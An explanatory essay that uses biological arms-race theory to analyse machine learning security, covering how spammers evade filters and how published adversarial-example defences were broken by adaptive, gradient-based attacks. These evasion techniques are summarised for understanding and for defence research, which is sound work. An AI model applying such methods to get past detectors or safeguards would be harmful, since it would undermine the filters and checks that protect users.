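# The evolutionary arms race as a model of attack and defence in machine learning security

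## What biologists mean by an arms race, and how security researchers took up the idea

In machine learning security, "arms race" is the everyday name for the contest between people who attack a model and people who defend it. A spammer rewords a message to get it past a filter, the operator retrains the filter on the reworded messages, and the spammer rewords again. Researchers also use the phrase for contests over image recognition, the detection of faked video and chatbot safeguards. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or legitimate mail. An adversary is a person who picks inputs to make such a system fail. In an adaptive attack, the adversary knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack to defeat it.

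Biologists use the term "arms race" for species that adapt against each other, and they have ways of checking whether a given contest qualifies. Their meaning is narrower than the loose one, which is little more than that both sides remain active.

### Foxes, rabbits and submarines

The biologists Dawkins and Krebs gave the standard account of evolutionary arms races in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). They argued that an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, may change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, and so give rise to a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, the result may be runaway escalation. Biologists call this two-way process reciprocal adaptation, meaning that each side changes because of what the other did. Queller and Strassmann's definition in *Evolutionary Conflict* (2018) requires it, since the faster evolution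 on both sides must be "specifically due to their conflict". If rabbits grow thicker coats because the winters have turned colder, they are not in an arms race with foxes, even if foxes happen to be getting faster at the time.

Dawkins and Krebs illustrated the idea with submarines. One submarine hunting one ship is like one fox chasing one rabbit. The arms race is the slower contest between designers, in which later submarines get better at sinking ships and later ships get better at surviving attacks. Biologists had therefore borrowed the idea from technology before security researchers applied it to software.

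Some arms races are symmetric, with both sides improving the same kind of trait, as when males of one species compete for mates. Others are asymmetric, with one side improving at attack and the other at defence. The example in the 1979 paper is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Its hosts are very good at spotting a cuckoo egg but oddly bad at spotting a cuckoo chick, and Dawkins and Krebs hoped the arms-race idea would help explain why. The race between spam and spam filters is also asymmetric.

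The paper's best-known explanation of why one side gets ahead is the life-dinner principle, which the two biologists took from a fable of Aesop's. The rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for a meal. A rabbit that loses the race leaves no more offspring, while a fox that loses can still breed, so genes for slowness last longer among foxes. More generally, the side with more to lose from each encounter is under stronger pressure to adapt.

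Dawkins himself supplied the counterweight in 1982. Under the rare-enemy principle, prey adapt little to an enemy that they seldom meet, however deadly the meeting. Nobody seems to have set the two principles against each other in a formal model until McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, did so. In their model each predator attacks at a rate *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a number *b* measures how quickly failed hunts shorten a predator's life. They compare how much each side's lifespan would gain from a small change in *p*. Selection turns out to be stronger on the prey only when

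*b* < (*ap*)² × (number of predators ÷ number of prey) × (predators' background death rate ÷ prey's background death rate)

where the background rates cover deaths from all other causes. Suppose that each predator attacks once per unit of time, that half the attacks succeed, and that the background rates are equal. With one prey animal per predator, the life-dinner principle holds for any *b* below 0.25. With ten prey per predator the limit drops to 0.025. Since prey usually do outnumber their predators, often heavily, the rare-enemy principle can easily win.

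In a further model by McLean and colleagues, both species evolve running speed. When one side gets far ahead, the pressure to improve weakens on both, because a slightly faster rabbit still gets caught. The models hold population sizes fixed and ignore the drawbacks of being fast, so they are weak evidence about real foxes. But they show that the stakes of a single encounter are a poor predictor of which side wins the race.

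Dawkins and Krebs listed four possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other extinct. One may reach its optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Or the race may cycle indefinitely.

### Escalation, cycling and how to tell them apart

Endless cycling has since become a subject of its own. In escalation, both sides improve in one direction, so that later versions also beat the opponent's earlier ones. In cycling, each side adapts to the opponent's current form and loses its advantage over older forms. Biologists call cycling fluctuating selection, or Red Queen dynamics, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place, but usage varies. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* (Råberg, Alacid and colleagues, 2014) uses "Red Queen"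 only for cycling, while *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) also uses it for escalation and for a "chase", in which the victim keeps evolving something new and the exploiter keeps evolving to catch up.

Cycling depends on trade-offs, such as when resisting one strain of a parasite makes a host more susceptible to another. Parasites adapt to whichever host type is common, while rare types escape and multiply. Once a rare type becomes common, the parasites adapt to it in turn. Without such a trade-off, hosts can accumulate defences, and the contest escalates.

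The two patterns look much alike from inside the contest, because in both each side is always responding to the other. The time-shift test distinguishes them by matching one side against past, present and future versions of its opponent. The table below gives invented figures for the percentage of attacks that succeed when three generations of attackers (A1 to A3) face three generations of defenders (D1 to D3).

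| | Escalation: D1 | D2 | D3 | Cycling: D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| A2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| A3 | 95 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 |

Under both escalation and cycling, attackers and defenders of the same generation are evenly matched, and each attacker does well against the defender one generation back. The two patterns differ only when the oldest and newest generations are paired, so comparing only neighbouring generations would show no difference. Under escalation, the newest attack easily beats the oldest defence, and the oldest attack fails against the newest defence. Under cycling, the newest attack is no longer effective against the oldest defence, and the oldest attack works again because the newest defence no longer guards against it.

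Biologists have run the test on bacteria and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) describes one experiment in which researchers froze samples of both as they evolved together. The bacteria were most resistant to the ancestral phages and least resistant to phages from 15 bacterial generations in the future, as expected if both sides were adapting. On horse chestnut leaves, by contrast, phages were most infective to bacteria from the recent past and less infective to those from four months earlier, which suggests cycling.

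The choice of time window can distort the result. In one study, researchers revived water fleas and a bacterial parasite from layers of lake sediment and found that the parasites did best against hosts of their own time. The researchers suspected that the layers were too far apart to capture faster changes in between. Penczykowski and colleagues warn that too short a window may not reach back to the point where an old advantage disappears, in which case cycling looks like escalation.

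The pattern can also change during a contest. Brockhurst and colleagues describe bacteria and phages in a laboratory that escalated for a long time and then began cycling, apparently because the accumulated resistance had reduced the bacteria's fitness. The same pair of species escalates in a nutrient-rich broth and cycles in soil, where resistance reduces fitness more. Råberg and colleagues suspect that escalation is so common in the laboratory partly because the experiments are short and the broth is rich. They think the evidence so far favours cycling in nature, but they want more studies.

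The test should be easier to run with software. To bring back an old opponent, biologists have to revive organisms preserved in a freezer or a lake bed, whereas anyone who has kept an old spam filter and an old mailbox can run the filter on the saved email.

### From metaphor to simulation

In 2004 the magazine *IEEE Security and Privacy* published Somayaji's *How to Win an Evolutionary Arms Race*. In the same year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues published the first formal model of a classifier and an adversary that respond to each other.

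O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues take the biology more literally in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020). They use genetic programming, which selects, mutates and crosses small computer programs as if they were organisms, to evolve one population of attacks on a network and another of defences. In each round, the computer produces new attacks, scores them against the current defences, and replaces the worst existing attack with the best new one if the new one scores better. It then does the same for the defences. They aim to show network designers possible attacks before anyone launches them.

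Such simulations go wrong in ways that a biologist would recognise. The opponents may be so weak or so strong that neither side is under pressure to change. They may go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Or a population may lose the ability to beat an opponent that it used to beat. Programmers counter this with archives of old opponents, which new ones must also face. The archives are needed because two populations can adapt to each other indefinitely without either of them getting better overall.

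O'Reilly and colleagues also interpret real denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it cannot serve anyone else, in evolutionary terms. Attackers drop what fails and modify what works, and defenders respond. The paper describes the result as an escalating arms race, and also as Red Queen-like, because the number of attacks barely changes over time. A steady number of attacks does not show whether the two sides are escalating or cycling, because it would stay steady if both were improving at the same pace or if neither were improving.

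### Where the borrowed idea strains

Doubts about the arms-race model predate most of its uses in machine learning. In *The Ecology of Malware* (2008), Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues disputed the conventional advice that defenders must keep "raising the bar" for malware writers. They argued that this at best delayed attackers, and that the delay was shrinking. In their invented example, a new defence might once have taken 30 minutes and the attackers' response two days, but by 2008 the defence might take a couple of hours and the response minutes.

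Crandall and colleagues also objected to the picture of an arms race between two sides. Malicious programs compete with one another for the same machines, and the people who write them can neither predict nor control the outcome. They found strong statistical evidence of such competition in two years of records from a decoy system. One likely cause was that attackers who had taken over a computer patched the hole that a rival worm used, because the worm kept rebooting the machine. They hoped defenders could exploit such patterns, but left the defences to future work.

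*Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that includes biologists and computer scientists, compares computer security with the immune system and lists the differences. Natural selection works through small genetic changes and favours solutions to problems that organisms have already met. Engineers can in principle replace a whole design and prepare for an attack that has not happened, though in practice they often keep old decisions. Attackers also plan, as in the SolarWinds break-in, which a series of random mutations would be unlikely to have produced. Intruders inserted hidden code into a company's software while the company was assembling it, and customers then installed the code as a trusted update.

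Evolution and security also differ in what counts as success. In evolution only reproduction counts, while a security team has to keep a system usable and affordable. A mail filter that blocked every message would stop all spam, but it would be useless because it would also block legitimate mail.

Schrom and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage, more because of speed than because of what each side stands to lose. An attacker can try many attacks in private and launch only the best one, much as parasites have shorter generations and larger populations than their hosts. Defences that learn during an attack can reduce this advantage.

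They also observe that, among people, the threat of a race can make both sides escalate without any attack taking place. A company may add safeguards because of a rumour, so growing defences are not enough to show that it has adapted to anything an attacker did.

Calling the contest over a spam filter, an image classifier, a deepfake detector or a chatbot's safeguards an "arms race" leaves three questions open. Is each side adapting to the other, or did one change for other reasons? Does the contest escalate, so that the newest defence still stops the oldest attacks, or does it cycle? Which side has the advantage, given what each stands to lose, how often they meet and how fast each can change?

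## Spam filters: the contest written as a game, and twelve years of evidence

The record of attack and defence is unusually good for spam. Researchers have collected spam since 1998 through spam traps, which are addresses set up only to attract junk mail, and old versions of at least one popular filter are still available to run.

By 2004 spammers had learned to pad their messages with innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Garbling a product name makes an advertisement worse for everyone who reads it, and it is hard to see why anyone would do it except to get past a filter, so the spammers, at least, were plainly adapting to their opponent.

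### A game between a spammer and a filter

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a two-player game. Their filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a log-odds score, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The score might be positive for "pills" and negative for "seminar". The filter adds up the scores for a message, plus a term for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

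The threshold depends on the penalties for mistakes. In the experiments, the filter gained 1 point for each message it sorted correctly and lost 1 for each spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment. At a penalty of 10, the filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam are better than 5.5 to 1, and at a penalty of 1,000, only if they are better than about 500 to 1.

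The filter's average payoff is

Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) × [*F*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *V*(*x*)]

and the spammer's is

Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) × [*S*(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))]

Here *x* is the original message, *y* is its true class (spam or legitimate), and *P*(*x*, *y*) is how often the two occur together. *A*(*x*) is the message after the spammer alters it, and *C* is the filter's verdict. *F* and *S* are the verdict's value to the filter and to the spammer. *V*(*x*) is the cost of measuring whatever the filter examines, which is close to zero for email. *W* is the cost of the alterations, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. Legitimate mail arrives unaltered.

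For each message that the filter would block, the spammer looks for the cheapest disguise:

minimise Σ *wᵢdᵢ* subject to Σ *gᵢdᵢ* ≥ gap(*x*), where each *dᵢ* is 0 or 1

The gap is how far the message lies above the threshold. Each possible change *i* costs *wᵢ* and lowers the total by *gᵢ*, and *dᵢ* is 1 if the spammer makes the change. No word can change in two ways at once. The spammer uses the cheapest disguise only if it costs less than the gain from getting the message through.

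Suppose a message scores 3.0 above the filter's threshold, and the spammer can add three words that lower the score by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by 1. The best two words lower the score by only 2.5, so the spammer needs all three, which lower it by 3.3 and reduce the payoff by 3. The spammer adds them if getting through is worth 20, but if it is worth only 2, the spammer leaves the message alone and the filter blocks it.

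An adversary-aware filter calculates which spam messages the spammer would have altered into the one it received, and adds their probabilities to the probability of seeing this message as spam. In the example, the disguised message scores 0.3 below the threshold, so an ordinary filter passes it. The adversary-aware filter also counts the probability of the original message without the three words, which may be enough for it to classify the disguised message as spam.

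By the same reasoning, if a message looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the lack of a disguise suggests that no spammer sent it.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 for each message that got through. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages were missed when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10.

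| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Adds words, at 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms, at 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter but didn't help the spammer against the aware filter. Using synonyms worked better against the aware filter, though it still caught about two-thirds of the spam. The aware filter also blocked less legitimate mail. When the spammer added words, it blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

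### Why the repeated game goes in circles

Dalvi and colleagues then continued the version of the game in which the spammer can only add words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the latest filter on that filter's verdicts and designed the best disguise against the copy. The filter then adapted to the new disguise. The two sides never settled, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

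Suppose "seminar" rarely appears in spam. The spammer adds it to every message, and a filter trained on those messages stops treating the word as a sign of legitimate mail, so the spammer drops it. A filter trained on the next round of spam, which no longer contains "seminar", treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer brings it back.

This is cycling, because an old attack works again once the filter has adapted to a newer one. Each round, the filter is retrained only on that round's mail, so it loses what it learned from earlier attacks. An archive of old spam might have broken the cycle, as archives of old opponents do in evolutionary simulations, but Dalvi and colleagues did not try one.

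The result also depends on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer knows exactly how the original filter weighs each word. In the repeated game, the spammer keeps modelling the filter as naive Bayes, although the filter has become more complicated. Dalvi and colleagues defend this simplification because the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the real filter. But a spammer who understood the aware filter might behave differently, and they left that case to future work.

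They also considered evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, but its usual assumptions did not fit. These are an infinite population of players who meet at random, symmetric payoffs, and offspring in proportion to success. The payoffs to a spammer and a filter differ, and neither has offspring. The repeated game therefore produces, without natural selection, a pattern that biologists would recognise.

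### An attacker who has to experiment

Real spammers cannot look up a filter's word weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed an attacker who could only send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones arrived.

The attacker starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate one that it passes, and treats the legitimate message as a heavily altered version of the spam. The attacker undoes the alterations one at a time, then tries to replace pairs of them with a single new one, keeping each step only if the message still gets through and stopping when no step of either kind works. Lowd and Meek proved that the result has at most twice as many alterations as the best possible disguise, even though the attacker never works out the filter's word weights, as long as every alteration is equally bad for the attacker and the filter adds up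 those weights as naive Bayes does.

They tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using a list of 1,000 common English words, the attacker typically beat a naive Bayes filter by changing 34 words, after about 25,000 test messages. Beating a maximum entropy filter typically took 12 word changes and about 10,000 test messages. Even in the worst case, the attacker changed only 50% more words than the minimum needed. But in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attack could not begin because the attacker found no single change that altered the filter's decision.

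So keeping a filter's weights secret is weak protection. But 25,000 test messages is a lot for one disguised email, although Lowd and Meek say a cleverer method would need far fewer. Their filter also did not change during the attack. They asked whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after it is retrained, and left the question open.

### Six old filters and 2.2 million messages

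SpamAssassin is a free filter that checks each message against hundreds of rules, one of which looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Every rule that matches adds to the message's score, and the filter marks the message as spam if the score is above a threshold, usually 5. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six releases of the filter, dated 2002 to 2009, each on the same 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010.

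This has the same design as a time-shift test, because it tests each year's spam against past, present and future filters. They did not present it as one, so reading the results as escalation or cycling goes beyond their own conclusions.

Each release after the first did best against spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release did on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers drop their tactics once a new release detects them. They are probably right, but this pattern alone does not prove it, because a filter built from last year's spam will fit that spam best even if spammers change their tactics for other reasons.

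They also sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. The table shows the percentage of each group that each release caught. The bottom row is an average of the four groups, weighted by size.

| Group of messages | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| "Classical" spam, most common around 2002–2004 | 41% | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
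| Most common from about 2004 | 36% | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| All messages | 100% | 30 | 39 | 35 | 44 | 80 | 87 |

Most of the table looks like escalation. The 2009 release caught about 87% of the whole archive and the 2002 release about 30%. Later releases were also better at catching classical spam than the releases in use when that spam was sent. The spammers improved too, since the kinds of spam that spread after 2004 got past nearly all the older filters.

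The top row looks more like cycling. The newest release caught none of the oldest group, while the 2002 release caught 17% of it. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that an even earlier release had caught these messages, and that SpamAssassin's developers later dropped the rules because such spam had become rare. Each new release dropped between 122 and 347 rules. By 2010 the oldest group was growing slightly again. The share of spam that the 2007 release detected best was also growing slightly again, and the researchers suggest that spammers may have returned to a tactic that the 2009 release handled badly.

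In a clearer case of an old trick coming back, *Vintage Spam Recipes* (Hines, 2009) reported that the security company Symantec was again seeing spam hidden in the HTML code of email attachments. The trick had once been so common that filter makers concentrated on stopping it, and spammers had moved on to others, such as putting their text into images.

On balance the evidence favours lasting improvement, with some cycling where developers dropped old defences. However, the archive contains no legitimate mail, so a release that flagged more of everything would look better in the table. The archive is also unbalanced. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) attributes a 2006 spike to one trap address that received huge numbers of near-identical messages. This spike would make the releases built soon afterwards look better than they were.

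Calais Guerra and colleagues also had to switch off every rule that used an outside blacklist, because they could not recover the old blacklists for every year. Their results therefore apply to message content, not to the whole filter.

Among bacteria, cycling begins when resistance makes them less fit. Old defences burden a spam filter differently. Each extra rule takes time to run and may block a legitimate message, and it brings no benefit once the trick it targets has disappeared. Developers can still restore a discarded rule from an old release at any time. Calais Guerra and colleagues similarly recommend combining old and new filters.

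### Tricks that died out and tricks that lasted

If spammers respond to filters, a trick should become rarer once filters detect it. Pu and Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) followed the tricks behind 495 SpamAssassin tests through the same spam archive. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), which repeated the study, reports that 236 of these tricks died out, 64 persisted and 195 followed a more complicated course.

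In their own collection of about 169,000 messages, Irwin and Friedman classed 316 tricks as extinct, 197 as persistent and 111 as complex. The two sets of figures are hard to compare, because Pu and Webb had not published their sorting rules, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent new ones. Their "extinct" category also includes tricks that never appeared in the collection, which inflates the count.

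Calais Guerra and colleagues added the date on which SpamAssassin began to detect each trick. Invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam before detection to 1% afterwards, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after detection, and declined only after 2008. A rule only adds to a message's score, so a trick may still benefit spammers even when the filter detects it.

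Most tricks became rarer after detection, but this too is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and whatever is unusually common now is likely to be less common later. Tricks that hide words in HTML code began to decline at the end of 2003, and Pu and Webb credited filters with the decline. SpamAssassin's rules against those tricks appeared only in June 2004, so they cannot have started it, though other filters may have caught the tricks sooner.

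Wang and colleagues, who followed the archive to 2013, found that the share of spam containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in between. Links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Cycling would produce repeated peaks, but without filters from the same years we cannot tell whether spammers were responding to them.

Spammers did not all change their tricks at the same time. In 2010 the newest filter release was the best match for only about 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were still using old bulk-mail software. They warn that a filter designed against a single evolving enemy may let old spam back in.

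### Spam filtering now

Columbia Engineering reported in 2025 that AI had generated more than half of the spam studied by researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. The study's lead author, Hao, said that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and had not changed their strategies.

Attackers also appear to be testing different wordings to see which ones get past defences, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Lowd and Meek's attacker did much the same, but a language model makes the variants easier to write.

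Rewording does make filters that rely on text less effective. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint on phishing emails (which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money) before and after language models rephrased them. Detection dropped substantially, according to a later summary in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025).

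But large providers do not judge mail by its wording alone. Gmail now permanently rejects bulk mail from senders who break its rules, as TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* reports, and better writing does not prevent this. Google has also adopted language models, and one trained on spam, phishing and malware helps Gmail block 20% more spam than before, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024).

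Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At those rates, no more than about 10,000 spam messages a minute would get through, or about one every six months for each of the 2.5 billion users Google reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* in December 2024. The percentage is Google's own, and a provider can count only the spam that it or its users recognise.

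Independent testers get similar figures for commercial security products, as distinct from the big mail providers' built-in filters. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) covers eleven products tested in June 2026, most of which did very well. In that test, Bitdefender's product caught 99.982% of spam and 99.940% of phishing without blocking any legitimate mail. The test used live email from a time when much spam was already machine-written, so better wording has evidently not been enough to defeat the best filters.

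The most notable attacks in that test depended less on wording than on who appeared to be sending the message. One attacker sent a fake warning about a suspended web domain through Jira, a widely used project-tracking service. Another sent a purchase order from what was probably a hijacked Microsoft 365 account, with the harmful part in a linked document. A filter has good reason to trust such senders and cannot block them without also losing legitimate mail.

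## Adversarial examples: why published defences kept failing

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns images. For example, changing the colours in a photograph of a truck by amounts too small to see can make a classifier label it a frog instead. Researchers have been publishing defences for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken most of them. Nearly all of this contest has taken place in academic papers, whereas spammers and filter developers work on live mail.

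### The advantage of moving second

Let *x* be an image with the correct label *y*, and let *f* be the classifier. An altered image *x′* is an adversarial example if

‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*

The bound ε limits the size of the change. Without it, an attacker could replace the picture of the truck with a picture of a frog. Researchers measure the change in several ways, such as the number of altered pixels (L0), the straight-line distance between the two images (L2), or the largest change to any single colour value (L∞). Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common L∞ bound lets the attacker change each one by at most 8.

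To find such an image, the attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the classifier moves away from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss shows how it would respond to a slight change in each colour value. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back within the bound if necessary, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times:

*xᵢ₊₁* = Proj(*xᵢ* + α · normalise(∇*L*(*xᵢ*, *y*)))

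Here α is the step size, ∇*L* is the gradient and Proj returns the result to the permitted range. Computing the gradient requires full access to the model. Researchers usually assume the attacker has that access, because a defence that works only while its design is secret is not worth much.

The attacker has a large advantage from moving second. A researcher designs a defence, tests it against known attacks and publishes it, after which it is fixed. An attacker can then study it at leisure and needs to report only the attempt that worked. By contrast, the filter in Dalvi and colleagues' spam game could retrain after each attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the burden of proof is also unequal, because a defender has to show that no attack works and a single successful attack is enough to refute that.

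### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

A classifier computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T*, the "temperature", is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels, and runs it at a temperature of 1.

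To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, the network has to learn to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual. Suppose the scores for two classes would normally be 5 and 3, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Scores of 500 and 300 give the second class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and stops.

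Distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores again before computing the gradient and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. They fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of a set of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they then built three stronger attacks, one for each of three measures of distance, which succeeded on every image. Distillation did force them to make somewhat larger changes, raising the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small photographs.

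According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), some of distillation's designers later revised it to deal with the hidden gradients, so at least these designers were adapting to an attack.

### Ten detectors

Classifying altered images correctly had proved hard, so other researchers tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. An attacker with full knowledge beat all ten.

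One of the detectors was a classifier retrained to put adversarial images in a class of their own. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about the extra class could treat it as one more class to avoid, and succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger.

Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the images' edges, which are almost always blank in that dataset but which attacks tend to alter. The difference disappeared on photographs.

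The most effective detector ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, and rejected any image whose label kept changing. The first attack designed against it failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, the changes had to be five times as large, but they were still invisible.

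For all ten detectors they kept the same basic search method and changed what it was searching for.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

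The effect is easiest to see in thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but a larger change still alters the row and can fool the classifier.

Other defences added randomness, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time it was computed. Still others passed the image through so many stages of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

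Athalye and colleagues found a way around each kind of defence. For staircase defences, they ran the image through the real defence but computed the gradient as if the steps were a smooth ramp. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded images at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over that many possibilities as "computationally impossible". Averaging cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. For defences with too many stages, they used a smooth approximation or restated the problem to avoid the long calculation.

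Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The two defences that performed as their designers claimed both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Even so, one classifier labelled only 47% of attacked images correctly, and the other only 15%, even with a tighter limit on how much the attacker could change each image.

The same study listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Another is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change to the input. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye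 and colleagues had said that the list might not cover every case.

### Thirteen more

Designers responded to these failures by testing harder. Almost none of the defences published by 2017 had faced an adaptive attack in their designers' own tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and still got past every one.

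"Got past" here means the attacks reduced accuracy well below what the designers had reported, though not always to zero. Tramèr and colleagues selected the thirteen defences to cover different ideas, but they reported on every one they selected. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

A common mistake was to test a new defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. Two years after the ICLR study, one defence deliberately scrambled its gradients. Another defence, a detector, included a check that would have stopped the attack that beat a similar detector in 2018. Its designers tested it with an attack that combined four objectives, and their code omitted a standard step. A simpler attack reduced accuracy to zero.

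The most instructive case is a defence that used a separate detector for each class. Its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. But the designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool all the detectors, when fooling one was enough. Correcting the attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in the other.

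### Which side had to improve?

The table shows what the attackers needed to beat each set of defences.

| Study | Defences | Result | What the attackers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner on distillation | 1 | Broken | Small changes to a standard attack |
| Carlini and Wagner on detectors | 10 | All evaded | An existing attack with a new loss for each |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 broken fully, 1 partly | Some new techniques |
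| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All circumvented | Known techniques, fitted by hand |

Only the 2018 defences clearly pushed attackers to invent new methods. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that by 2020 the tools for testing defences properly already existed, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Both sides adapted, since defenders changed their designs and tests in response to earlier attacks, but most of the pressure to improve fell on the defenders.

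Whether the contest escalated depends on whether an old attack still counts as old once someone has adapted it. Old attacks run exactly as published often fail against a new defence, as they did against distillation, and that looks like escalation. But they work again once someone adapts them to the new defence, and many of the new defences had never been robust. A phage from a biologist's freezer cannot be adapted in this way. The contest did not cycle either, because attackers could still beat older defences after moving on to newer ones.

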